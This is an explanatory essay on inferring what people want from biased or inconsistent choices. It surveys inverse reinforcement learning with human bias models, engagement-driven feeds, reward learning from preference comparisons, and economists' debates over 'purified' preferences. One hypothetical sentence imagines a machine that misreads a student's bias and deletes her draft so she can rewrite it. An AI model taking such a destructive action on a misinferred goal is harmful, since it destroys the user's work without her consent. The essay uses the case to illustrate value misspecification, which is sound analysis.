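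In his postscripts, Lewis suggests using evidence from other people. We interpret the internal states of a defective pocket calculator by what those states do in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Eva's state when she sees the cake might count as a craving that overrides her wants because it works that way in most people, even if nothing in her own behaviour marks it as one. Such comparisons give an observer much more evidence, and psychologists have spent decades collecting it. But Lewis accepts that several interpretations of a whole population could tie for best. He concludes that where they conflict, there is no fact about what the person wants.

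## Does knowing how people err solve the problem?

An observer who cannot find a person's errors in her behaviour can draw on the many errors psychologists have catalogued, such as giving in to whatever is close at hand, underestimating how long a job will take, and believing one controls chance events. If he builds one of these errors into the planner, he can ask which reward function would have led someone with that error to act as she did. This gives him the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed he needs, with some research to support it.

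The observer has to pick the right error, though. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. One who knows that people usually underestimate can infer that she wanted to finish earlier. But one who assumes she is biased towards immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine that believed this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

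### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers people's wants and errors together from the routes they take to find a place to eat in a small imaginary town. One walker sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but turns left just before it and eats at a doughnut shop. Another reaches the café by a longer path that avoids the doughnut shop.

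The program explains both walks by hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of temptation in which a reward that is d steps away counts for only

U / (1 + k × d)

where U is its full value and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 8 to the walker and a café meal 15. (These numbers are invented.) The shop is three steps away, the café is four steps away by the short route, and the detour takes six.

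| Where she stands | Doughnut | Café by the short route | Café by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8/4 = 2 | 15/5 = 3 | 15/7 = 2.1 |
| At the shop door | 8/1 = 8 | 15/2 = 7.5 | |

She prefers the café at the start but the doughnut once she reaches the shop door. If she discounted by a fixed percentage per step, she would never switch, because the two values would keep the same ratio wherever she stood. Her route depends on whether she foresees the switch. A naive walker expects to keep preferring the café, so she takes the short route and ends up eating the doughnut. A sophisticated walker knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, which is worth 2 to her now, and that the detour will end in a café meal worth 2.1, so she takes the detour.

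To work backwards from a walk, the program considers many possible people, who differ in their rewards, beliefs, impatience, noisiness and self-knowledge, and calculates how likely each would be to take that walk. If the walker in the example is naive and values doughnuts at 8, she must value the café at more than 10, because she set off towards it, and at less than 16, because she stopped at the doughnut shop. The program can therefore infer that she values the café more than the doughnut she ate.

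She may also simply like doughnuts, but someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to the shop's other branch, which is closer to where she started. To explain the walk by taste, the observer has to suppose that she prefers the farther branch or doesn't know that the nearer one is open. The detour leads past a noodle shop, so if that shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there and settled for the café when she found it shut.

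Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges in three experiments. In one, 120 people saw a walker go to the café twice and then take either the doughnut walk or the detour. They rated four explanations, and the highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for the doughnut walk and avoiding temptation for the detour. In another, the judges knew nothing about the walker's past or what she knew about the town. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations for the doughnut walk, and 40 did so for the detour. The program's three likeliest kinds of explanation matched the judges'. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both, because temptation produces these walks only if the values fall in a narrow range. In the invented example, a sophisticated walker takes the detour only if the café is worth between 14 and 16.

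The third experiment tested the inference about wants directly. Fifty judges saw the same walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the detour. A program that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. When the model included temptation, the program gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café, and 54 percent of the judges said she does. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but the judges' figure has a margin of error of 7 points either way, so they may have been evenly split. Still, about half of them chose the café even though she went there less often, which shows that people don't just count visits.

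Human judges are also a doubtful standard. If people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, a program that agrees with them has the same assumptions, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority. The program's formula includes one such assumption, that U, the value before discounting, is what the walker wants and the discounting is her error. This favours her preference at the start of the walk over her preference at the door, where she would rather have the doughnut. Most people would probably do the same, but the walks don't require it.

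### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer knows her bias.

The doughnut shop shows how. Suppose a walker values the café at 15 and the observer wants to know how much she likes doughnuts. If she is perfectly patient, she will go to the café whether a doughnut is worth 1 to her or 14, so her walk says almost nothing about doughnuts. If she is naive and k is 1, she will stop at the shop whenever a doughnut is worth more than 7.5. The observer learns which side of 7.5 she is on. What matters is how much behaviour varies with what the person wants, and rational people with different wants often do the same thing. In information theory, the measure of this is

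I(wants; behaviour) = H(wants) − H(wants | behaviour)

where H is the observer's uncertainty, before seeing the behaviour in the first term and after seeing it in the second. If people with every possible set of wants would behave identically, the two terms are equal and the observer learns nothing.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of departure from rationality in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. Given 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight were, at some strength, more informative about what the agent wanted than rationality was. The exception was a bias that gives losses more weight than gains. They then simulated a driver merging into traffic and an observer inferring which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever he wanted, and the observer's typical probability for the right set was 25 percent,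 no better than guessing. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and the observer's typical probability rose to 50 percent.

In these simulations the observer knew exactly which error the person was making. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a biased person as merely noisy, the results were often worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his initial guess. This happens because he expects random errors to average out, but a bias repeats the same error. Suppose an observer thinks a walker is equally likely to prefer the café or the doughnut shop, and assumes that people choose the better option nine times out of ten. After watching her stop for doughnuts three times, he is 99.9 percent sure that she prefers them, since three errors in a row would be very unlikely. If she is a naive walker who prefers the café,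 each stop makes him surer of something false, and he would have done better to stay at 50 percent.

The observer may not need to know the bias exactly. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed the errors were random. An observer who mistook one model of short-sightedness for another also did better.

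None of this involved real people because, according to Chan and colleagues, nobody could have checked the inferences. To do so, researchers would need to know what a person wants, and they would have to learn that from her behaviour or her own report. Both may contain the errors the researchers are studying.

### When the description is slightly wrong

No description of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters how quickly the inference gets worse as the description becomes less accurate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

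The discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model of how people behave and any record of what someone did, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose wants are far from those the observer infers. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the record, for instance by making her unusually fond of turning the wheel precisely 31.4 degrees. Hong and colleagues consider her too contrived to worry about.

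Their encouraging result excludes such people and gives the bound

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between model and behaviour

The gap is an average over the situations the person gets into, and c measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes one reward from its neighbours. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error. This holds, roughly, if making something more rewarding never brings back an action that it has already made less attractive. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

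They then tested the idea on people, using a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and an observer has to infer the pad's position from how the player flies. Ten people played, and a program learned to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for expert pilots could mistake the crash site for the target. As the researchers moved the observer's model of the player step by step from an expert pilot towards the imitation, the inferred position became more accurate, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in that position.

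Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, because a reward function and its opposite are close by that measure if all the numbers are tiny, even though they reward opposite behaviour. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 they are almost unrelated.

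By this measure, an observer who is wrong about a person's discount factor by any amount, however small, has no guarantee of an error below 0.5. The same is true if he is slightly wrong about where actions lead. This seems incredible at first, but it follows from the harmless ambiguity in Anna's kitchen, where a bonus for entering and a matching charge for leaving had no effect on her behaviour. They cancel only at one discount factor. Suppose the observer assumes 0.99 and the true figure is 0.98. A bonus of any size fits what he sees, including a bonus of 1,000. But at Anna's true discount factor, each step that ends in the kitchen leaves a remainder of

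(0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10

If coffee is worth 3 to her, a reward function that contains this remainder is mostly about being in the kitchen. Economists' estimates of how much people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

One kind of mistake is harmless by this measure: an observer can be completely wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank her policies correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a related 2022 paper, examines how much error an observer has to remove from the model before he can trust the result.

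The two groups disagree less than it seems. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the behaviour best, which rules out the kitchen bonus. In their experiments the observer knew everything about what the person wanted except a single number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and consider the worst case. Real observers are somewhere in between, since they can rule out some reward functions, such as one in which Anna values standing in kitchens for its own sake. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions in advance might restore a guarantee, provided that the true one is not excluded. So an error model can be somewhat wrong and still useful if the observer already knows most of what the person wants, which is a reasonable assumption for a landing game but much less so for human values in general.

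### Learning the errors from data

An observer could try to learn the whole planner from examples instead of writing errors into it by hand. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network that learns to produce a simulated person's behaviour from a map and a reward function. They can then run the trained network in reverse to infer the reward function from behaviour on a new map.

Because of the impossibility result, the network needs assumptions about the person it observes. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This doesn't rule out a person who always fails to get what she wants, so they also assume either that she is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Under the second assumption, the observer learns how she errs in those tasks and uses this to interpret her behaviour in the others.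 For example, he could learn how badly a student underestimates durations from her train journeys, where she obviously wants to arrive on time, and use this to interpret her missed deadlines. This works only if she misjudges essays the way she misjudges journeys, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned inaccurately, and this worsened the inferences far more than learning the biases improved them, even when some of the rewards were known. An exact model of a rational person did better, though it was slightly wrong. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers would need a middle way between pure learning and known biases, at least for the foreseeable future. Better networks may well plan more accurately, but training them will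 still require knowing what someone wanted in the training tasks, or assuming that she was good at getting it.

### People who are still finding out

All of these models assume that a person knows what she likes. Often she doesn't. She might try comedies, westerns and documentaries before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. Her early choices are neither errors in the usual sense nor reliable evidence of her taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning them herself.

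They consider two kinds of learner. The first is any learner whose average regret vanishes. Regret here is the total enjoyment she has missed by not choosing the best option every time:

Regret(T) = Σ (R(best option) − R(option chosen at time t)), summed over T choices

If she has lost 10 units in total after 100 films and 100 units after 10,000, her average loss per film has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. Any way of learning meets the definition if her average loss eventually becomes small.

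An observer can find such a learner's favourite by guessing each evening that she wants only what she chose the evening before. If he had been choosing for her on this basis, the total enjoyment lost would be at most her own regret plus 1. The extra 1 covers the first evening, when he has nothing to go on (enjoyment runs from 0 to 1). His average loss therefore shrinks to zero as hers does.

But he cannot learn how much she likes the alternatives. Suppose she watches only thrillers from the first evening. She has no regret whether she loves thrillers and gets nothing from other films or likes all films equally. Whatever numbers he guesses, they will be wrong in at least one of these cases by at least half the distance between the two, and watching more thrillers with her will never reduce the error. He can confidently recommend a thriller, but he does not know what to suggest when none is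 available.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a learner who chooses noisily and whose estimates of her own enjoyment approach the truth. She sometimes keeps choosing options she likes less, and the observer can infer how much she likes them from how often she does so, as with Anna's cups of tea. If he knows β, his average error in estimating the strength of her wants shrinks to zero. They conjecture, but have not proved, that he can also come to match the probabilities with which she would choose if she knew her own tastes, by a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. They also point out that their noisy learner is an implausible model of a person with limited abilities, because she would need a perfect estimate of every option's value to make errors in exactly the right proportions.

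So if a person learns efficiently and stops experimenting, her behaviour reveals little of what she wants. As with the patient walker, this makes it harder to learn values by watching experts.

### Clicks and stated wishes

Social media companies make inferences of this kind on an enormous scale. They use engagement, meaning what people have clicked on, shared and replied to, to decide what to show them next. A company that treats engagement as a measure of what its users want is relying on revealed preference. The posts in a feed are always within easy reach, like the doughnut at the shop door.

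In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user as having two minds. One decides from moment to moment whether to keep scrolling, and the other cares about whether the time was well spent. The company in their model sincerely wants to make its users happy but can see only their engagement. People stay longer and are happier if the company makes its posts more worthwhile. They also stay longer if it makes the posts harder to put down, but then they may be less happy. Whether engagement is a good guide to users' happiness therefore depends on which kind of change produced it, and the company can't tell this from engagement alone.

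In a 2025 audit of Twitter published in *PNAS Nexus*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm chose for users with the posts those users would have seen in reverse chronological order, and asked the users about both. The algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but it also risked surrounding people with others who already agreed with them.

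In this case there is good reason to trust the stated wish more than the click. People click before they have read a post and judge it afterwards, so a click is partly a guess about the post. By the time they judge it, the pull of the headline has also passed. The walker who sees the café and the shop from a distance is in a similar position. But people give up a little time when they click and nothing when they answer, and their answers may describe the reader they would like to be. A wish to see less of the other side can also be sincere and still be bad for the user or for everybody else.

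Learning what people want from their answers also requires a model of how they err. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied how people choose between two short clips of behaviour. Such choices are commonly used to train AI systems. Most earlier work had assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards favours the first car, because only the second has touched anything. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second, because its driver did the right thing. They proposed that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. This predicted real people's answers better than adding up rewards did, and systems trained on it behaved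 more as people wanted. An observer can therefore draw different conclusions about what people want from the same answers, depending on how the observer thinks people arrived at them.

The disagreement between people's clicks and their answers is more useful than either alone, so it would be a mistake to replace clicks with answers and treat the answers as the truth. If someone clicks on angry posts every evening and says every morning that she wishes she hadn't, temptation explains both, while a simple taste for anger explains them only if her complaints are insincere. An observer can also look for choices that match what she says and require her to give something up. A user who sets a timer to lock herself out of the app is like the walker who takes the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop. The judges' possible explanations for the detour included wanting variety or liking a long walk,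 but similar explanations are less plausible for the timer because few people enjoy setting one.

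## Is there a consistent preference beneath inconsistent choices?

The methods described so far all assume that people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. Eva's friend can't tell whether she wants cake or health more, but he assumes that she wants one of them more, and that moving the cake doesn't change which. Many psychologists doubt this. They think people often don't rank two options until somebody asks them to, and then form a ranking from whatever the question brings to mind. If they're right, correcting such a person's errors wouldn't reveal what she wanted all along, because she had no definite preference before she was asked.

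### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1973 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a study they had run in the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where gamblers played for their own money. One pair of bets looked like this:

| Bet | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of losing 24 chips | 9 chips |
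| Long shot | 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of losing 5 chips | 9 chips |

The gamblers chose between the bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one if they owned it. They chose the two bets about equally often. But they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time, as did 87 percent of those who had chosen the likely win.

Suppose one of these gamblers would sell the likely win for 8 chips but the long shot for no less than 12. Then she prefers the likely win to the long shot, the long shot to 10 chips, and 10 chips to the likely win, so no ranking of the three can fit all her preferences.

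If the gamblers had been indifferent and answered at random, reversals in the other direction should have been about as common, but only around one in nine of those who chose the long shot put a higher price on the likely win. The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose, but when they name a price, they start from the amount they could win, which, like the price, is in chips, and don't come down far enough.

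Lichtenstein and Slovic had found the same pattern in a laboratory in 1971. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the bet more likely to win. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the effect came from careless experimental design. They paid their subjects real money, ruled out several alternative explanations, and still found the effect.

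### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. For each product, they asked each student whether he would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of his social security number, and then asked for the most he would pay. Some of the purchases were real, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

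Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. They seemed to know which items they valued more, but not how much they valued each one.

This is a problem for Samuelson's method. A student who starts from a high number can still buy less as the price rises and never contradict himself. He would pass the consistency test perfectly, although he would have bought different amounts with a different social security number.

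The size of the effect is in doubt, however. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a companion experiment, on how much people wanted to be paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect than the original. Preference reversals have replicated far more reliably.

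Describing the same exchange differently can also change how much people value something. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told that a mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from these figures whether the sellers valued it too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

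### Removing the errors

Economists who want to advise governments or patients need a way to decide what is good for people whose choices conflict. A common approach in behavioural welfare economics is to treat the conflicts as errors of reasoning and work out the person's "purified preference", meaning what they would have chosen without those errors. In the terms used for Eva, the economist describes Eva's planner, including its biases, and uses that description to infer her reward function.

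The best-known version comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, which recommends arranging people's options so that their choices make them better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a more exact procedure in 2001. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. His answers are inconsistent by the standard of expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, with numbers for how the patient distorts probabilities and for how much more he minds losses than he likes gains. She then resets these numbers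 to the values expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to choose for him.

Some errors are easy to identify. Infante and colleagues accept that people have probably made a mistake if confusing tariffs lead them to buy exactly the same electricity from a more expensive supplier. Those options can be ranked objectively by price, but no similar ranking exists for valuing a mug or choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar.

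They are less convinced by the correction of the patient's answers. Many people feel that going from a 99 percent chance of a large prize to certainty matters more than going from 10 to 11 percent. In symbols, where w(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p,

w(1.00) − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

The procedure treats this as a distortion. The patient chooses as if he had false beliefs about the probabilities, but he was told what they were, and if the doctor asked him how likely a 1 percent outcome was, he would say 1 percent. His choice would be an error of reasoning only if he had been trying to calculate expected utility, and there is little reason to think that people do this.

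### Joe in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues' main objection to purification is that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, miscalculates, and sometimes fails to carry out its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the agent would have done if the shell had worked properly. Economists don't believe that people are literally built like this, but Infante and colleagues argue that the method makes sense only if people are treated as if they were.

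They test the idea on a man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He takes whichever is at the front of the counter and would pay slightly more for it. The manager has read *Nudge* and wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's purified preference. So she imagines SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and asks whether the position of the cake would still affect his choice.

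Joe may not be inconsistent. He prefers the cake at the front to the fruit at the back, and the fruit at the front to the cake at the back. These preferences contradict each other only if the cake counts as the same thing in both places, and decision theory has no rule about what to count as the same. But most people would say that the position of a cake is no reason to eat it, and Infante and colleagues grant this for the sake of argument.

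SuperReasoner then can't think the cake is better just because it is at the front. If his reasoning told him that fruit was better overall, he would have the self-control to take it wherever it was. But suppose his reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because he knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but still has to decide how to weigh health against enjoyment. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a correct formula for this. He has Joe's feelings, so he is still drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning if he chooses it for that reason. His choices can therefore depend on the display, as Joe's do, so removing every error has not produced a stable preference.

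If a fully rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap, arbitrarily if necessary. The manager would have no way to discover which ranking SuperReasoner had invented, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues also consider whether the inner agent could be what psychologists call System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking that can overrule quick, automatic responses. They think this is unlikely. Deliberate thinking evolved later and seems to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no particular reason to think it can produce a complete ranking by itself.

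The case depends on the assumption that reasoning leaves the choice open, which seems right for many choices between good things of different kinds. A post on the London School of Economics website makes the same point about desires for health or tasty food, which are vague and may have no single correct way of being combined. A person's surroundings may lead her to balance them slightly differently on different days without making a mistake on any of them. But the assumption is less plausible for someone with diabetes, for whom health matters far more than taste.

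### Joe in front of the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of purification was among those criticised, replied that we can tell what Joe wants without assuming he has an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and we can say that he prefers fruit.

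Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* by adding detail to the example. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the counter without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Hausman takes the regret at the mirror as evidence of what Joe really wants, but doesn't explain why Joe's judgement there should count for more than his judgement at the counter. Asking Joe which judgement better represents his true self doesn't help, since his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

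This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that Joe has no stable preference. He might give the same answer at the mirror, at work and in bed, and a different one only at the counter. Most people would then discount what he wants at the counter, much as they discount what Eva wants when she sees the cake. But they would be adding the assumption that a want lasting across many situations counts for more than a brief one, and someone who values spontaneity could reject that.

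Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues point to preference reversals as a problem for this approach. Asking people to choose between two bets seems unbiased, and so does asking what each bet is worth to them, but the answers conflict. Asking more people both questions wouldn't show which one reveals the true preference.

They also argue that to explain why Joe takes the cake, a psychologist needs to know how the display affects his attention and how his attention affects the weight he gives to pleasure and health. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Defenders of purification could fairly answer that they are trying to advise Joe, not explain what he does. But they also claim to advise him by his own standards, which must then exist somewhere in his psychology.

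### Coherence without an inner agent

A defender of purification can drop the idea of a hidden reasoner and define purified preferences by how a person's attitudes fit together. Joe's purified preferences are then those of a version of Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are rationally coherent, and who is otherwise as similar to Joe as possible. Nothing in the real Joe's head has to produce these preferences, just as a teacher can correct an inconsistent essay without believing that a consistent one is hidden in the pupil's mind.

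Coherence requires, among other things, that a person who intends to reach a goal also intends to take any step he believes is necessary and up to him. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows that he can choose it. If he intends to take the cake, his attitudes conflict. Changing that one intention removes the conflict, so the coherent version of Joe most similar to the actual one takes the fruit.

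This avoids the charge of bad psychology, but it is not enough to determine what Joe wants. He could also become coherent with a single change by giving up his intention to stay healthy. The defender can break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people, which is sensible but doesn't come from Joe's attitudes. It also requires treating a preference as evidence of what is good for someone, rather than as what makes it good for him. If Joe's welfare consisted only of satisfying his preferences, the defender would have nothing else to consult when two sets of preferences tied.

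The example also makes Joe more incoherent than he needs to be. Hardly anyone believes that staying healthy requires refusing this particular slice of cake. The Joe who values both health and small pleasures, and hasn't decided how much of one to give up for the other, may satisfy every requirement already. Coherence can show that his attitudes conflict, but many of the choices that puzzle economists may come from attitudes that don't conflict and merely leave something undecided. (The argument continues: Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, takes up the inner-agent objection on behalf of theories that base welfare on informed preferences.)

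### Keeping only what survives

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in two papers from 2007 and 2009. They separate the options a person chooses among from the conditions of the choice that the observer considers irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as how a cafeteria displays its food. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

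Suppose Mia would choose a mug over any sum below $3, but once she owned the mug, she would refuse to sell it for less than $7. Whether or not she owns it, she would choose the mug over $2 and $8 over the mug. An observer can therefore say that the mug is worth between $2 and $8 to her. This method can't determine whether she would be better off with the mug or with $5.

The ranking that remains after this filtering can never run in a circle, however erratic the person is. If A were better than B, B better than C and C better than A, she could never choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would have a better one beside it. Since she does choose something, such a circle is impossible. The observer therefore gets a partial ranking without loops, and doesn't have to assume that she has a hidden complete one.

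If Joe takes whatever is at the front, the method doesn't rank cake against fruit. It is least useful when choices vary most, which is often when people want advice. Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to discard choices made when something impaired the person's attention, understanding or ability to do what she intended. Discarding Mia's answers as an owner would put the mug at $3, and discarding her other answers would put it at $7. But she understood both questions, so this rule doesn't justify discarding either set.

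The observer also has to decide which conditions are irrelevant, and behaviour doesn't settle that. Suppose Dan's second week was cold. An observer who thinks the weather is irrelevant will draw no conclusion about whether he prefers coffee or tea, while one who treats tea on a cold day as a different option from tea on a warm day will find two consistent preferences, one for each kind of weather.

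### Which principle to give up

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that such decisions express the economist's own values, and that economists should state them openly. Many would like to hold all of these principles:

- What is good for a person should be inferred from that person's own choices.
- What is good for a person shouldn't depend on irrelevant features of the situation.
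- Each person is the best judge of what is good for him or her.

The principles agree if people choose the same way in every situation, but the last two contradict each other if people's choices depend on the situation. When Joe takes the cake from one counter and the fruit from another, either what is good for him depends on how the food is displayed, or he was wrong at least once.

The conflict is clearest in an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Subjects chose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 72 percent preferred the certain programme. When a different group read the same options described by how many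 would die, 78 percent preferred the gamble. Even if the wording should make no difference, the subjects' answers don't determine which programme people ought to prefer.

Sugden, who co-wrote the attack on purification, is willing to give up the idea of a stable ranking. He thinks economists should be concerned with people's opportunities to get what they want at the time, however often that changes. This respects Joe both at the counter and at the mirror, but makes it hard to object when a seller exploits a weakness that the buyer doesn't know he has. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev look for a middle way. They think the principle most worth keeping is that welfare should be inferred from people's own choices, and warn that economists may violate it by defining welfare in advance. To leave room for errors, they propose "consumer autonomy", a weaker version of the principle that people are the best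 judges of their own good.

### Can anyone test for an error?

Much of this dispute would matter less if there were a reliable test for mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's aims and pursued them with perfect skill would have chosen differently.

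In a typical task, a person chose between a 50 percent chance of $30 and a sure payment of either $14 or $16. The gamble is worth $15 on average, and across the tasks the sure payment was $1 above the gamble's average as often as $1 below it. Someone who cared only about averages would take the sure payment half the time, but people took it about three quarters of the time. Such caution over a dollar could be a real preference or a mistake.

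Researchers can test whether people understood the options by having them fill in the chances and payments. They can also ask people to rate their confidence in the choice from 0 to 100. The third test is to look for the same behaviour in a task with a right answer. For this third test, Bernheim and colleagues built riskless versions of the gambles, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount but people had to calculate it, for example as 0.5 × $30.

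| Test | How often people took the sure payment, or its riskless counterpart | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75 percent if they described the options correctly, 67 percent if not | Caution is not a mistake |
| Confidence | 78 percent if confidence was 50 or more, 43 percent if it was lower | A lack of caution is the mistake |
| Comparison with riskless twins | 76 percent with risk, 64 percent without | Caution is a mistake |

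So an economist who relied on the confidence test would correct people's choices towards caution, while one who relied on the matching riskless tasks would correct them away from it. Further experiments revealed problems with both tests. When people gave their main reason for low confidence in a risky choice, only 22 percent of the reasons implied that they might have chosen badly. Half were simply that the chosen option was risky. The similarity between the risky and riskless tasks came largely from people who thought that the riskless ones involved risk. When the researchers made the absence of risk obvious, the similarity shrank sharply, but people remained as cautious about real risks as before.

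The test of understanding performed better but is narrow. In the riskless tasks, where the researchers knew the right answer, it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that economists need better tests. So it would be premature to call people's caution a true preference just because nobody has shown it to be a mistake.

Even a perfect test of this kind would not settle Joe's case. It would detect false beliefs about the options and failures to pick the best one by the chooser's own aims. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove that a person has the wrong aims. If someone knows everything about sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth the risk, no fact about sugar will show that she is mistaken. Their definition of an improvable choice also assumes that the chooser's aims are definite enough to make one option better than the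 other. Joe knows what is in the cake but has no settled view of how much his pleasure is worth.

### Are preferences the wrong thing to look for?

Another response is that preferences were never the right thing to look for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticise the assumptions that preferences can represent human values and that a machine serves people well if it satisfies their preferences. They think people construct their preferences from values, reasons and norms, and that an observer who records only how people rank their options misses much of this.

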